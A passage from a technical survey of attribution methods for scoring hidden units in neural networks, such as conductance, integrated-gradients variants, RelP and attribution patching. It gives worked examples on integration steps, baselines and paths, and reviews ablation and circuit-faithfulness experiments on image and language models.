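The two problems need different remedies. Kramár and colleagues insert the replacement query or key, recompute the softmax exactly, and use gradients only from there on. This takes less computation than two forward passes, but it corrects only the importance scores of queries and keys, because a neuron in an earlier layer still receives its gradient through the saturated softmax. Edin and colleagues instead compute the softmax gradient as if the attention scores were half as large, which makes the weights more equal and prevents the terms from cancelling. This approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, though they acknowledge that a real intervention may not change all of them. Zhang and Wang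 found the method less accurate than attribution patching at predicting the effects of single heads. RelP solves neither problem, because it freezes the attention weights.

### How many steps the integral needs

Path integration can handle a flat region above the layer, but every step takes a forward and a backward pass. Shilov and colleagues scored Llama's neurons on ten million prompts, so using 100 steps per prompt would take a billion passes in each direction. Integrating over each component separately takes even more passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with eight billion parameters.

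A smooth example from Sarpong and Commey shows why a few steps may not be enough. Let the output be 1 − e^(−5y), with y rising from 0 to 1. The output rises by 0.993, but its gradient at the end is only 0.034. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, the approximate conductance is:

| Steps | Approximate conductance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| Exact | 0.99 |

With a single step, the method is simply gradient × difference, so it has the same problem with saturation.

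Real networks can need far more steps. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, applied IG to the inputs of four BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers. They recorded the first number of steps at which the sum of the scores was within 5% of the actual change in the output. For the larger BERT model on news articles, more than 60 of 100 texts needed at most 100 steps, and 98 needed at most 1,000. But some texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps. These errors are relative to the change in the output, so they can be very large when the output barely changes.

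More steps didn't always reduce the error. Makino and colleagues explain that the gradient is often zero along most of the path and very large over a short stretch, which the steps may hit or miss. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 entirely between α = 0.1505 and α = 0.1555, where its gradient is 200. With 13 steps, one falls in this interval, and the estimate is 200/13, or about 15. With 100 steps, none does, and the estimate is 0. With 200 steps, the estimate is exactly 1, the correct value, but with 300 it is 0.67.

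Makino and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each input. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a language model, similarly used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output equals the numerical error of the total. The gap doesn't reveal errors in individual scores that cancel, for example if one unit's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low.

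Conductance may need fewer steps than IG on the inputs. Its finite sum uses each unit's recorded activation changes, which always add up to the unit's full change, so errors can come only from the gradient of g. If g is linear, a single step gives the exact answer. In Shrikumar and colleagues' digit classifier, where the output was a logit, going from 10 to 100 steps barely changed how well conductance predicted ablation. In one layer, the mean error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100. In the next layer, it was 255.5 with 10 steps and 255.7 with 100. Their network was small, and nobody seems to have repeated Makino and colleagues' measurements for conductance in a large language model.

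A conclusion based on an average of many scores can also stabilize with fewer steps than the individual scores need. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are, calculated using one to seven steps. The difference was 0.06 with one step (the confidence interval included zero), 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. One step would therefore not have been enough to detect the effect. The estimate looks stable from four steps on, but seven steps are too few to rule out a later change.

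### Noisy gradients and cheaper corrections

Another difficulty in deep networks is gradient shattering, in which the gradient varies rapidly and irregularly between nearby inputs. A score based on one gradient contains all of this noise, and an average over a few points may still contain much of it. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a modified gradient to choose neurons, based on layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from which RelP derives. Arora and colleagues also describe IG as noisy in deep models when they explain their switch to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten used by their version of IG.

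They cite Makino and colleagues for this, but that study provides little evidence that depth is the cause. Across three datasets, all 300 texts converged within 1,000 steps for the 12-layer BERT, and 296 did for the 24-layer one. For RoBERTa, the numbers were 294 and 296. Ten steps would also have been too few for many of those texts, so comparing RelP with ten-step IG doesn't necessarily show how the exact integral would perform.

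Several methods get more accuracy from the same computation. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose better points along the path and report that this cuts the computation by up to a factor of four. *IG-Lens* (2026) replaces the gradient at each step with the measured change in output over that step, so the total is exact for any number of steps. But it scores a layer's whole update, and dividing that score among the layer's units would still require gradients or ablation.

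Zhang and Wang's correction needs only one more backward pass than attribution patching. It adds a term for the output's curvature at the current activation, which works well if the output curves gently but can fail in a flat region. For min(y, 1) at y = 2, the gradient and the curvature are both zero, so the corrected score is too. For 1 − e^(−5y) at y = 1, the correction raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.12, while the true effect of removal is 0.99. Their multi-step version can leave the flat region, but each step needs additional passes.

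More steps can't solve every problem with the integral. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied IG to a language model's input, with an all-zeros baseline. The gradients were large near the baseline, where the inputs are unlike any real text, and they dominated the result. IG assigned too much importance to words early in the prompt and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". A finer sum would have the same problem, because the exact integral includes the same gradients.

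## Which baseline and which path?

The distortion that *Jacobian Scopes* found came from the choice of baseline. Scoring hidden units also requires a baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as separate choices. The baseline is what we compare the input with, and the path determines which intermediate points count. For inputs, the path is usually a straight line. For a hidden layer, we also have to decide whether to use the input's baseline and path, as conductance does, or give the layer its own.

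### Inheriting the baseline from the input

With conductance, the user chooses only a baseline input x′, and the network computes the baseline activations h(x′) from it. A unit whose activation stays constant along the whole path has zero conductance. If the baseline is a black image, IG gives black pixels zero attribution, and conductance therefore gives zero to any hidden unit whose receptive field contains only black pixels.

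Suppose x is the brightness of an image patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The unit y = ReLU(1 − x) detects dark patches, and the output equals y. In a picture of a blackbird the patch is black, so the unit's activation and the output are both 1. If the baseline is a black image, y stays at 1 along the whole path, so the unit's conductance is 0, even though setting the unit to zero would remove the entire output. With a white baseline, y rises from 0 to 1 and the conductance is 1. With a mid-grey baseline, the conductance is 1/2.

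Lundstrom and colleagues mention a tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white baseline, which gives 1/2 here. The problem should be smaller in deep layers, where a unit usually responds to a large part of the image, which is seldom all black.

Other changes of baseline also matter in practice. Liu and colleagues divide a neuron's conductance among the paths that lead from it to the output. They compared a black baseline with three others and found that both the ranking of the paths and the signs of their contributions changed. With a white baseline, every path's contribution was exactly zero on some images, which they attribute to the neuron being only weakly active there. They don't regard any one of these baselines as the correct one. Integrating from one image to another measures contributions to the difference between their outputs, while integrating from an empty image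 measures contributions to the output itself, minus the output for the empty image.

### Giving the layer its own baseline

Another way to give the dark-patch unit credit is to choose a baseline for the layer directly. In a ReLU network, zero is a natural choice because it signals that a feature is absent, which is why Lundstrom and colleagues set neurons to zero in their pruning experiments. The dark-patch unit scores 1 against this baseline. A black image is a poor substitute because it activates the unit fully.

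However, the layer's baseline may not correspond to any input. With a baseline of zero, the scores add up to g(y) − g(0) by completeness, but the network may not output g(0) for any image.

Apollo Research also points out that baselines chosen separately for each layer can be inconsistent. Suppose x is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and y = ReLU(x). The mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 1/2, but ReLU(0) = 0. If every layer uses its own mean as the baseline, the scores in one layer don't add up to the changes that the next layer starts from. Zero baselines can cause the same mismatch, because a sigmoid unit outputs 1/2 when its input is 0. Apollo Research had no principled way of choosing between zero and the mean. Conductance avoids the mismatch because it uses a single baseline input, which determines the baseline activations in every layer.

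### Zero, mean, counterfactual and sampled baselines

A small example shows how the common baselines differ. Suppose a layer has one unit with activation y, and the output is y². The activation is 3 on the input we want to explain, 1 on input A and 5 on input B. Every method that satisfies completeness gives the unit the same score for a given baseline, so only the choice of baseline matters.

| Baseline | Baseline activation | Score | Question answered |
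|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | How much does the output gain from the unit being active at all? |
| Mean of A and B | 3 | 0 | How much does it matter that the activation differs from its average? |
| Counterfactual, here input A | 1 | 8 | How much of the difference from input A comes through this unit? |
| Sampled, averaging the scores for A and B | 1 and 5 | −4 | How much of the difference from the average output comes through this unit? |

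The mean and the sampled baseline give different scores because the output is not linear. Its value at the mean activation is 9, but its mean value is 13. Lundstrom and colleagues state the version of completeness that holds for sampled baselines:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,X')\big]=F(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[F(X')\big]$$

where X′ is a baseline drawn at random. Sampling many baselines for every input takes a lot of computation. Expected gradients, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes as a simple modification of IG, needs only one backward pass per example. A single such score is noisy, so the method suits averages over many examples better than the explanation of one.

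A baseline of zero is convenient because it needs no second input, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites a warning that setting parts of a model to zero can break it even when those parts are unimportant. A baseline of mean activations is closer to the values the network normally produces, although the means of different units may never occur together on a real input.

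Researchers also sometimes compute scores with one baseline and test them with another. When Arora and colleagues have no second prompt to compare with, they score neurons against zero but test the selected neurons by setting the others to their means. The unit in the example above would score 9 but have no effect in the test. A unit with a large, nearly constant activation can therefore rank high even though replacing it with its mean changes almost nothing.

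Language models raise the question of what counts as the absence of a word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a model trained to fill in masked words, and uses the representation of the mask as the baseline for IG on the inputs. The model learned to treat the mask as "no information here". Models that predict the next word have no equivalent, since they never learned to treat a vector of zeros as missing information. The paper also says that the path from the mask to the word consists of states the model was trained on. This is certain only for the two ends, because training replaces whole words with the mask instead of blending the two.

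A counterfactual baseline avoids the question because it compares the prompt with another real prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the important parts of language models, emphasises that the choice of this second prompt largely defines the task. In the earlier example of John giving Mary a book, the second prompt could replace a name with a random one instead of swapping the two roles. The scores would then reflect what makes the model prefer "Mary" to that random name.

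Mueller and colleagues also compared reference values for attribution patching. On the task with the two names, they kept the highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 small, replaced the rest, and measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the full model's. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the distance was 0.03 for scores based on counterfactual activations, 0.29 for those based on means, and 0.30 for those based on values tuned to do as little harm as possible.

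They expected this result, because the test replaced the other connections with counterfactual activations. They had also trained a small model to use a known mechanism, so they could check whether the scores picked out the right connections. On this check, the mean baseline did slightly better than the counterfactual one, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Counterfactual baselines therefore did better on the first test partly because that test also used counterfactual activations.

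Counterfactual baselines do have a computational advantage. Hanna and colleagues needed only about three steps for their version of IG, compared with the 20 to 300 usually used for inputs. They suggest that the activations on two similar prompts are close together, unlike those on a photograph and a black image. They also suggest that three steps may be enough even if the integral is inaccurate, because selecting the right components may not require an accurate one.

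### IG-inputs and IG-activations

We need a path as well as a baseline. Two language-model methods from March 2024, neither of them conductance, handle the path differently.

Hanna and colleagues introduced IG-inputs to improve attribution patching, which gives a component no credit if its gradient happens to be zero on the original prompt. They used it to score connections between components, but the same formula works for units:

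$$\mathrm{IGinp}^{\,j}(x)=\big(h_j(x)-h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(h(x(\alpha))\big)\,d\alpha$$

The method blends the two inputs, averages the unit's gradient over the blends, and multiplies this average by the total change in the unit's activation. The average is the unit's internal influence along the line between the inputs. In the original, the change has the opposite sign because the score predicts the effect of replacing the activation.

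Averaging gradients over a path also works with output measures that attribution patching can't use, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its original ones. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original prompt, so every gradient there is zero, but the gradients on the blended inputs usually aren't.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced IG-activations, which interpolates the activations themselves:

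$$\mathrm{IGact}^{\,j}(x)=(y_j-y'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(y'+\alpha(y-y')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here y′ holds the activations on the second prompt, or zeros if there is no second prompt. Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients uses the same formula. Marks and colleagues present the score as an estimate of the effect of replacing one activation. As with knowledge neurons, the score equals that effect only if the other units in the layer stay fixed. To save computation, Marks and colleagues process all the units in a layer together, so the scores instead divide the change in output among the units.

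Each layer needs separate passes because the units of a later layer depend on those of an earlier one. With ten steps, scoring one set of units in each layer of a 32-layer model takes 320 forward and backward passes, compared with ten for IG-inputs.

The methods also differ when part of the signal bypasses the hidden units, as it does in a transformer. Suppose a hidden unit has activation y = x and the output is y·x, with the factor x reaching the output directly. Conductance and IG-inputs vary x from 0 to 1, so the direct signal changes along with the unit, and both methods give the unit a score of 1/2. IG-activations keeps the input at its actual value of 1 and changes only y, so the direct signal stays at 1 and the unit's score is 1, which is also how much the output drops when the unit is set to zero.

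Arora and colleagues describe IG-inputs as nearly identical to conductance, but with a "misspecified" integral. The unit may change slowly on one part of the path and quickly on another. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change that the unit makes at that point, whereas IG-inputs averages all the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. If G(α) is the unit's gradient and r(α) = dyⱼ/dα is the rate at which its activation changes, the two scores are

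$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}=\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,r(\alpha)\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{IGinp}^{\,j}=\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\int_0^1 r(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The difference between them is the covariance of G and r along the path. It is zero if the unit changes at a steady rate, if the gradient is constant, or if the rate and the gradient vary independently.

The criticism is mathematically correct, and the remedy takes almost no extra computation because both methods need the same forward and backward passes, and the forward passes already produce the intermediate activations that conductance uses. It is less clear how much the error matters in practice. *Matryoshka attribution* reports that versions of IG for hidden components agree strongly on the MIB benchmark, and concludes that activations in transformers change at a fairly steady rate when the inputs are interpolated. But nearly constant gradients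 would also produce this agreement. MIB also uses pairs of similar prompts, so the result may not hold for a zero baseline, where the path is much longer.

### One network, every score

A network with one hidden unit illustrates the effect of the choice of integral. Let the unit's activation be y = 2x² and the output be F = y², and let x go from 0 to 1. Then y rises from 0 to 2 and F from 0 to 4. Since the layer has no other unit, the whole change in F comes through y. At x = α on the input path, the gradient of F with respect to y is 2y = 4α².

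| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| Internal influence along the line | ∫ 4α² dα | 4/3 |
| IG-inputs | 2 × 4/3 | 8/3 |
| IG-activations | 2 × ∫ 4α dα | 4 |
| Conductance | ∫ 4α² · 4α dα | 4 |
| Drop in output when y is set to zero | 4 − 0 | 4 |

Gradient × activation is too high because it applies the steepest gradient to the entire change. Internal influence measures a different quantity, the average sensitivity of the output to y, so its value of 4/3 is not an error.

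IG-inputs is too low because it gives the two halves of the path equal weight, even though three quarters of the increase in y happens in the second half, where the gradient is largest. Conductance weights each half by how much y changes in it. IG-activations changes y itself at a steady rate, so an unweighted average of the gradients along its path is correct.

As the number of steps grows, conductance approaches 4 but IG-inputs approaches 8/3, so adding steps doesn't correct the error in IG-inputs. With five steps, conductance gives 5.06 and IG-inputs gives 3.52, which happens to be closer to 4. With 100 steps, conductance gives 4.05 and IG-inputs gives 2.71.

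Hanna and colleagues also tested a version without a path, which averages the gradients at the two ends and multiplies by the change in activation. Here it gives 2 × (0 + 4)/2 = 4, which is exact because the gradient 2y is linear in y. In their experiments, it was a strong competitor to IG-inputs.

The example gives no basis for choosing between conductance and IG-activations, because with a single unit, all paths from 0 to 2 give the same total. Comparing the paths requires at least two units.

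### Why the path might follow the layers below

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for the path that conductance follows by requiring the scores of hidden units to agree with those of the inputs. Their partition consistency axiom applies when the inputs and hidden units fall into matching groups, with each group of units depending only on its own group of inputs. The scores of each group of units must then have the same sum as the scores of the matching group of inputs.

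Their Theorem 2 states that, when the input scores come from IG, no method satisfies partition consistency if it uses a single path through the layer and chooses that path without regard to h, the part of the network below the layer. IG-activations is such a method.

The proof compares two networks. In the simpler one, each hidden unit copies an input, so partition consistency requires the unit scores to equal the IG scores for every possible g. The other network is

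$$y_1=x_1^2,\qquad y_2=x_2,\qquad g(y_1,y_2)=\sqrt{y_1}\;y_2$$

For non-negative inputs, the whole network computes x₁x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives each input 1/2, so y₁ and y₂ should also get 1/2 each. A method that ignores h must use the same path as it did in the network of copies, where its scores equalled those of IG. It therefore gives y₁ the score that IG would give if y₁ were an input, with both activations equal to t along a straight line:

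$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_1}\,dt=\int_0^1\frac{t}{2\sqrt t}\,dt=\frac12\int_0^1\sqrt t\,dt=\frac13$$

This is not 1/2, so the method violates the axiom. Dhamdhere and colleagues print 2/3 because they omit the factor of 1/2 from the derivative of the square root. The correct score of y₂ is 2/3, so giving both units 2/3 would make the total 4/3 instead of 1. The conclusion holds with either number. Their proof also cites a claim that Lerma and Lucas refuted, that IG is the only path method with certain properties, but the argument above doesn't need this claim.

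Conductance satisfies the axiom in this example. Its path is y₁ = α² and y₂ = α, so the gradient with respect to y₁ is α/(2α) = 1/2, and y₁ rises at the rate 2α. The product is α, and its integral is 1/2.

The same example shows that the straight-path score depends on the scale on which a unit represents its input. If y₁ is x₁ to the power p and g takes the matching root, the network still computes x₁x₂. The straight path gives y₁ a score of 1/(1 + p), which is 1/2 for p = 1 but 1/10 for p = 9. Conductance gives 1/2 for every p. If we think a unit's importance shouldn't depend on a re-encoding that the next layer undoes, this is a good reason to prefer conductance.

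Theorem 2 still has limited reach, because in most layers of real networks every unit depends on nearly all the inputs, so the only matching groups are the whole layer and the whole input. Partition consistency then requires only that the two totals agree, and a straight path between h(x′) and h(x) also meets this requirement when the layer is a complete cut. The theorem therefore matters to someone who wants a single rule that covers all networks and agrees with IG, but not to someone who scores hidden units without looking at the inputs.

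Apollo Research argues for the straight line from a different requirement. We can describe a layer's activations in any set of coordinates, including one where the activation vector lies along a single axis. Apollo Research argues that this coordinate should receive all the credit, because the others are zero. A straight line from zero stays on that axis, so it meets the requirement. A curved path leaves the axis and can give credit to coordinates that are zero at both ends.

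This argument is weaker for individual neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Arora and colleagues note that the activations there have preferred coordinates, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. There is therefore less reason to demand that scores behave well under every rotation. Still, the principle that an unchanged quantity should get no credit is plausible for neurons too, and conductance violates it.

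### A unit that ends where it began

Consider two hidden units, y = 4x(1 − x) and k = x, with the output F = y·k. As x goes from 0 to 1, k rises steadily from 0 to 1. The activation of y rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then returns to 0. The output is therefore 0 at both ends. Resetting y to its baseline value changes nothing, because it already has that value. Its conductance is nevertheless

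$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y}=\int_0^1 k\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\alpha\,(4-8\alpha)\,d\alpha=2-\frac83=-\frac23$$

The unit adds 1/6 to the output while it rises, because k is small then, and subtracts 5/6 while it falls, because k is large by then. Its conductance is therefore −2/3. The conductance of k is 2/3, so the two conductances add up to the total change in the output, which is zero.

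| Score | y | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal influence along the line | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
| IG-inputs | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| IG-activations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Drop in output when the unit alone is reset to its baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IG-inputs multiplies by a unit's total change, so a unit that ends where it began, such as y, always scores zero. This factor makes the method wrong in the previous network, but it helps here because resetting y has no effect. Resetting k has no effect either, yet IG-inputs gives k a score of 2/3, and the scores don't add up to the change in the output.

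IG on the inputs assigns zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. Conductance can assign nonzero attribution to a hidden unit that equals its baseline value, because the path of hidden-unit values need not be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone path methods are useful.

Along IG's straight-line path, the activation of a unit in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network can't both rise and fall, because the unit's weighted input changes at a constant rate and ReLU never reverses its direction. From the second layer on, a unit can combine signals that switch on at different points along the path, so its activation can rise and then fall. The agreement between IG variants on MIB suggests that such reversals have little effect when the baseline and input are similar prompts, but they have more chances to occur when the path starts at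 a black image or a vector of zeros.

Whether −2/3 is a sensible score for y depends on what we want to explain. Conductance accounts for how the output changed as the input moved from the baseline, including changes that later disappeared. It also lets us trace a unit's score back to individual inputs. Conductance is therefore the right choice for someone who has an IG map of an image and wants to know which units produced the map's bright regions.

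IG-activations compares two states of the layer, regardless of how the network got from one to the other. This suits a comparison of two prompts, where the intermediate blends of words are meaningless and we only want to know which differences in activation change the answer. It also suits an experiment that swaps activations between the prompts. If y were a neuron in such an experiment, its conductance of −2/3 would suggest that replacing its activation should raise the output, but the replacement would have no effect because y would have the same activation for both prompts.

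## Which scores find the units that matter?

The small examples above show that the scores can disagree, but not how often they disagree in real networks or which score is the better guide when they do. Researchers have compared the scores experimentally since 2018. Some tests remove one unit at a time, some remove many, and some keep a few and remove the rest. Each design suits some scores better than others.

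### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the image classifier Inception on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one by one, and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated this for the other scores and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the measured drop. They also compared the scores with ablation effects in a sentiment classifier, using 100 texts.

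| Score | Correlation, image classifier | Correlation, sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence along the line | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation ranks first in both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this kind of test biased towards it. The reference value also favours it. Switching off a filter sets its activations to zero, as gradient × activation assumes, while conductance starts from the activations on a black image, which need not be zero. In the sentiment classifier, only one layer of ten neurons lies between the filters and the logit, which limits the error of the tangent approximation. The ICLR version of the paper omits the image study.

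The result is still useful for someone who wants to remove single filters, because gradient × activation predicted the effects best and needs only one backward pass. But correlation doesn't depend on scale. A score that was twice the true effect for every filter would still have a correlation of 1, so 0.92 is weak evidence of how well gradient × activation predicts the size of an effect.

The low figures for internal influence are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it measures the response to a small change in activation, and switching off these filters changed their activations by different amounts. Multiplying internal influence by each unit's change from the baseline would have given IG-inputs, a fairer comparison in this test.

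Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove before the image classifier changed its answer. When they chose filters by conductance, they had to remove an average of 3.7 out of 5,484, and more than ten for only three of the 100 images. When they removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the answer changed for only five images. This test favours scores that estimate how much each filter supports the current answer. They report no figure for gradient × activation, the strongest competing score, so we can't tell whether conductance would have outperformed it too.

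### Choosing filters that identify a class

In another experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for filters that are typical of a class of images. They used four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of kinds of boat and two chosen at random. For each score, they combined the filters' values over about 30 training images per class and kept the filters with the highest totals for any class. They then trained a linear classifier on these filters alone and tested it on about 20 new images per class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the accuracy over all four sets, in per cent.

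| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence along the line | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Conductance leads at every size, by 12 points with five filters and by 3 points with twenty. The results for five filters are probably the least reliable, because the procedure doesn't require them to cover all five classes. If a score runs high for one class, most of the chosen filters could be for that class. In the boat set, internal influence beat conductance with 15 filters, 71.95% to 70.73%, but the percentages imply a difference of one image.

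The test doesn't involve ablation, so it avoids the bias towards gradient × activation, but it has a different bias. The new classifier's only inputs are the filters' activations, so it needs filters whose activations differ between the classes. Conductance and gradient × activation both include the size of the activation or its change, whereas internal influence includes neither. The final measurement also doesn't involve the original network, so a filter that tracks "cheeseburger" perfectly would help the new classifier even if nothing later in Inception used it.

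### Removing many units at once

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the scores of a group of neurons predict how removing the whole group changes the output. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them all to those values. The error is the difference between the sum of the neurons' scores and the actual change in the output.

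| Score | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Gradient × difference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, with RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Because conductance and DeepLIFT satisfy completeness, they would exactly predict the effect of resetting the entire layer. Gradient × difference is the natural estimate of the effect of resetting a single neuron. Resetting a tenth of the layer falls between these cases, so the design is fairly neutral, and every score is tested on the same set of neurons.

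Conductance, gradient × difference and the Rescale rule have almost the same errors, possibly because the baseline is a black image. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an image by a positive α multiplies every activation by α, so no ReLU switches on or off between the black image and the digit. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and all three methods give identical scores. If the biases in this network were small, the test could hardly have distinguished the three methods.

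The remaining error would then come from interactions. Resetting many neurons together changes which later units are active, and none of the three methods accounts for that. RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, cut the error in the second layer by 43%. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the good result for gradient × difference, and advise against using the method in most cases because of saturation.

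Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units in ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier, by their average conductance over the training images, then removed them in order. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy. Removing the lowest-ranked units first generally preserved accuracy better than removing units in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as one might expect in a classifier with a thousand classes.

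Their results for a single class complicate this explanation. When they averaged conductance only over pictures of lemons, the order of removal mattered in the second-to-last layer too. Removing units at random left the network much less reliable at recognising lemons than the median class, while first removing the units with the lowest conductance for lemons left it more reliable. So the units in this layer differ in importance for a given class, and averaging over all the classes hides the difference. They compared conductance only with random order, so the experiment supports conductance as a guide but doesn't show that it beats any other score.

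In BERT, conductance beat internal influence when Lu and colleagues kept only the chosen word representations and set the others to zero. Their own method did better still. It builds a chain through the network one step at a time, choosing each representation for its influence along the chain so far, whereas conductance ranks the representations in each layer separately. They report that these chains account for the model's performance 25% more accurately on average than methods that work layer by layer. A test that keeps so little of the network favours methods that choose units that work together, because a high-scoring unit is of little use if the test sets the units that feed it to zero.

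### Keeping only a circuit

Most current tests of these scores on language models rank the components by score, keep a small set of the top ones, ablate the rest, and measure how much of a particular behaviour survives. Researchers call the part they keep a circuit, meaning a set of components, sometimes with the connections between them, that should account for the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues evaluate circuits with two measures. Let m(C) be the average output when only the circuit C keeps its normal activations, m(M) the output of the full model, and m(∅) the output when every component is ablated. Then

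$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \mathrm{Completeness}(C)=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal faithfulness is 1, meaning the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. The ideal completeness is 0, meaning none of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed. We will call this circuit completeness to distinguish it from the unrelated completeness of IG, where scores add up to the change in the output.

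The earlier example with output min(y₁ + y₂, 1) shows why both measures are necessary. Both activations are 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The circuit that contains only y₁ still outputs 1, so its faithfulness is perfect. But y₂ alone also outputs 1, so the circuit's completeness is 1, the worst value. Only the circuit with both units has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

A perfect predictor of single removals would score both units at zero and rank them below any unit with a tiny effect of its own, whereas conductance gives each 1/2. In principle, then, scores that divide up the output should do better on circuit tests than scores that predict single removals, because these tests remove nearly everything at once.

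### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They used four types of sentence from Marks and colleagues, for example "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has". The output was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs, replacing everything they removed with mean activations.

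With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. IG-activations needed more neurons for the same result, even though it uses ten backward passes. RelP also kept its advantage when the baseline was zero instead of a second sentence.

There may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because a neuron counts separately at each word position. The circuit contains only feed-forward neurons, so it leaves out whatever the attention heads contribute. The comparison also doesn't include conductance.

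The choice of units mattered more than the choice of score. Marks and colleagues had used the output of each feed-forward block, which mixes the neurons together. Scoring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller with the same version of IG.

### Whole components on MIB

The benchmark MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, applies circuit tests to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are choosing between two names, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions, and answering science questions at an easy and a hard level. Its components are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them, so its results don't carry over directly to individual neurons. MIB replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then summarises faithfulness over all circuit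 sizes, where k is the proportion of the model that the circuit keeps:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{Faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Better circuits have a higher CPR and a lower CMD. If components are added in a random order, faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the model and then rises to 1, which gives a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. The two measures disagree when a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If its logit difference is three times the model's, its faithfulness is 3, which is three times as good as a perfect match under CPR but an error of 2 under CMD.

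Arora and colleagues report CMD for Llama 3.1, combining their own results for RelP with published results for the other methods:

| Score | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
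| IG-activations, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
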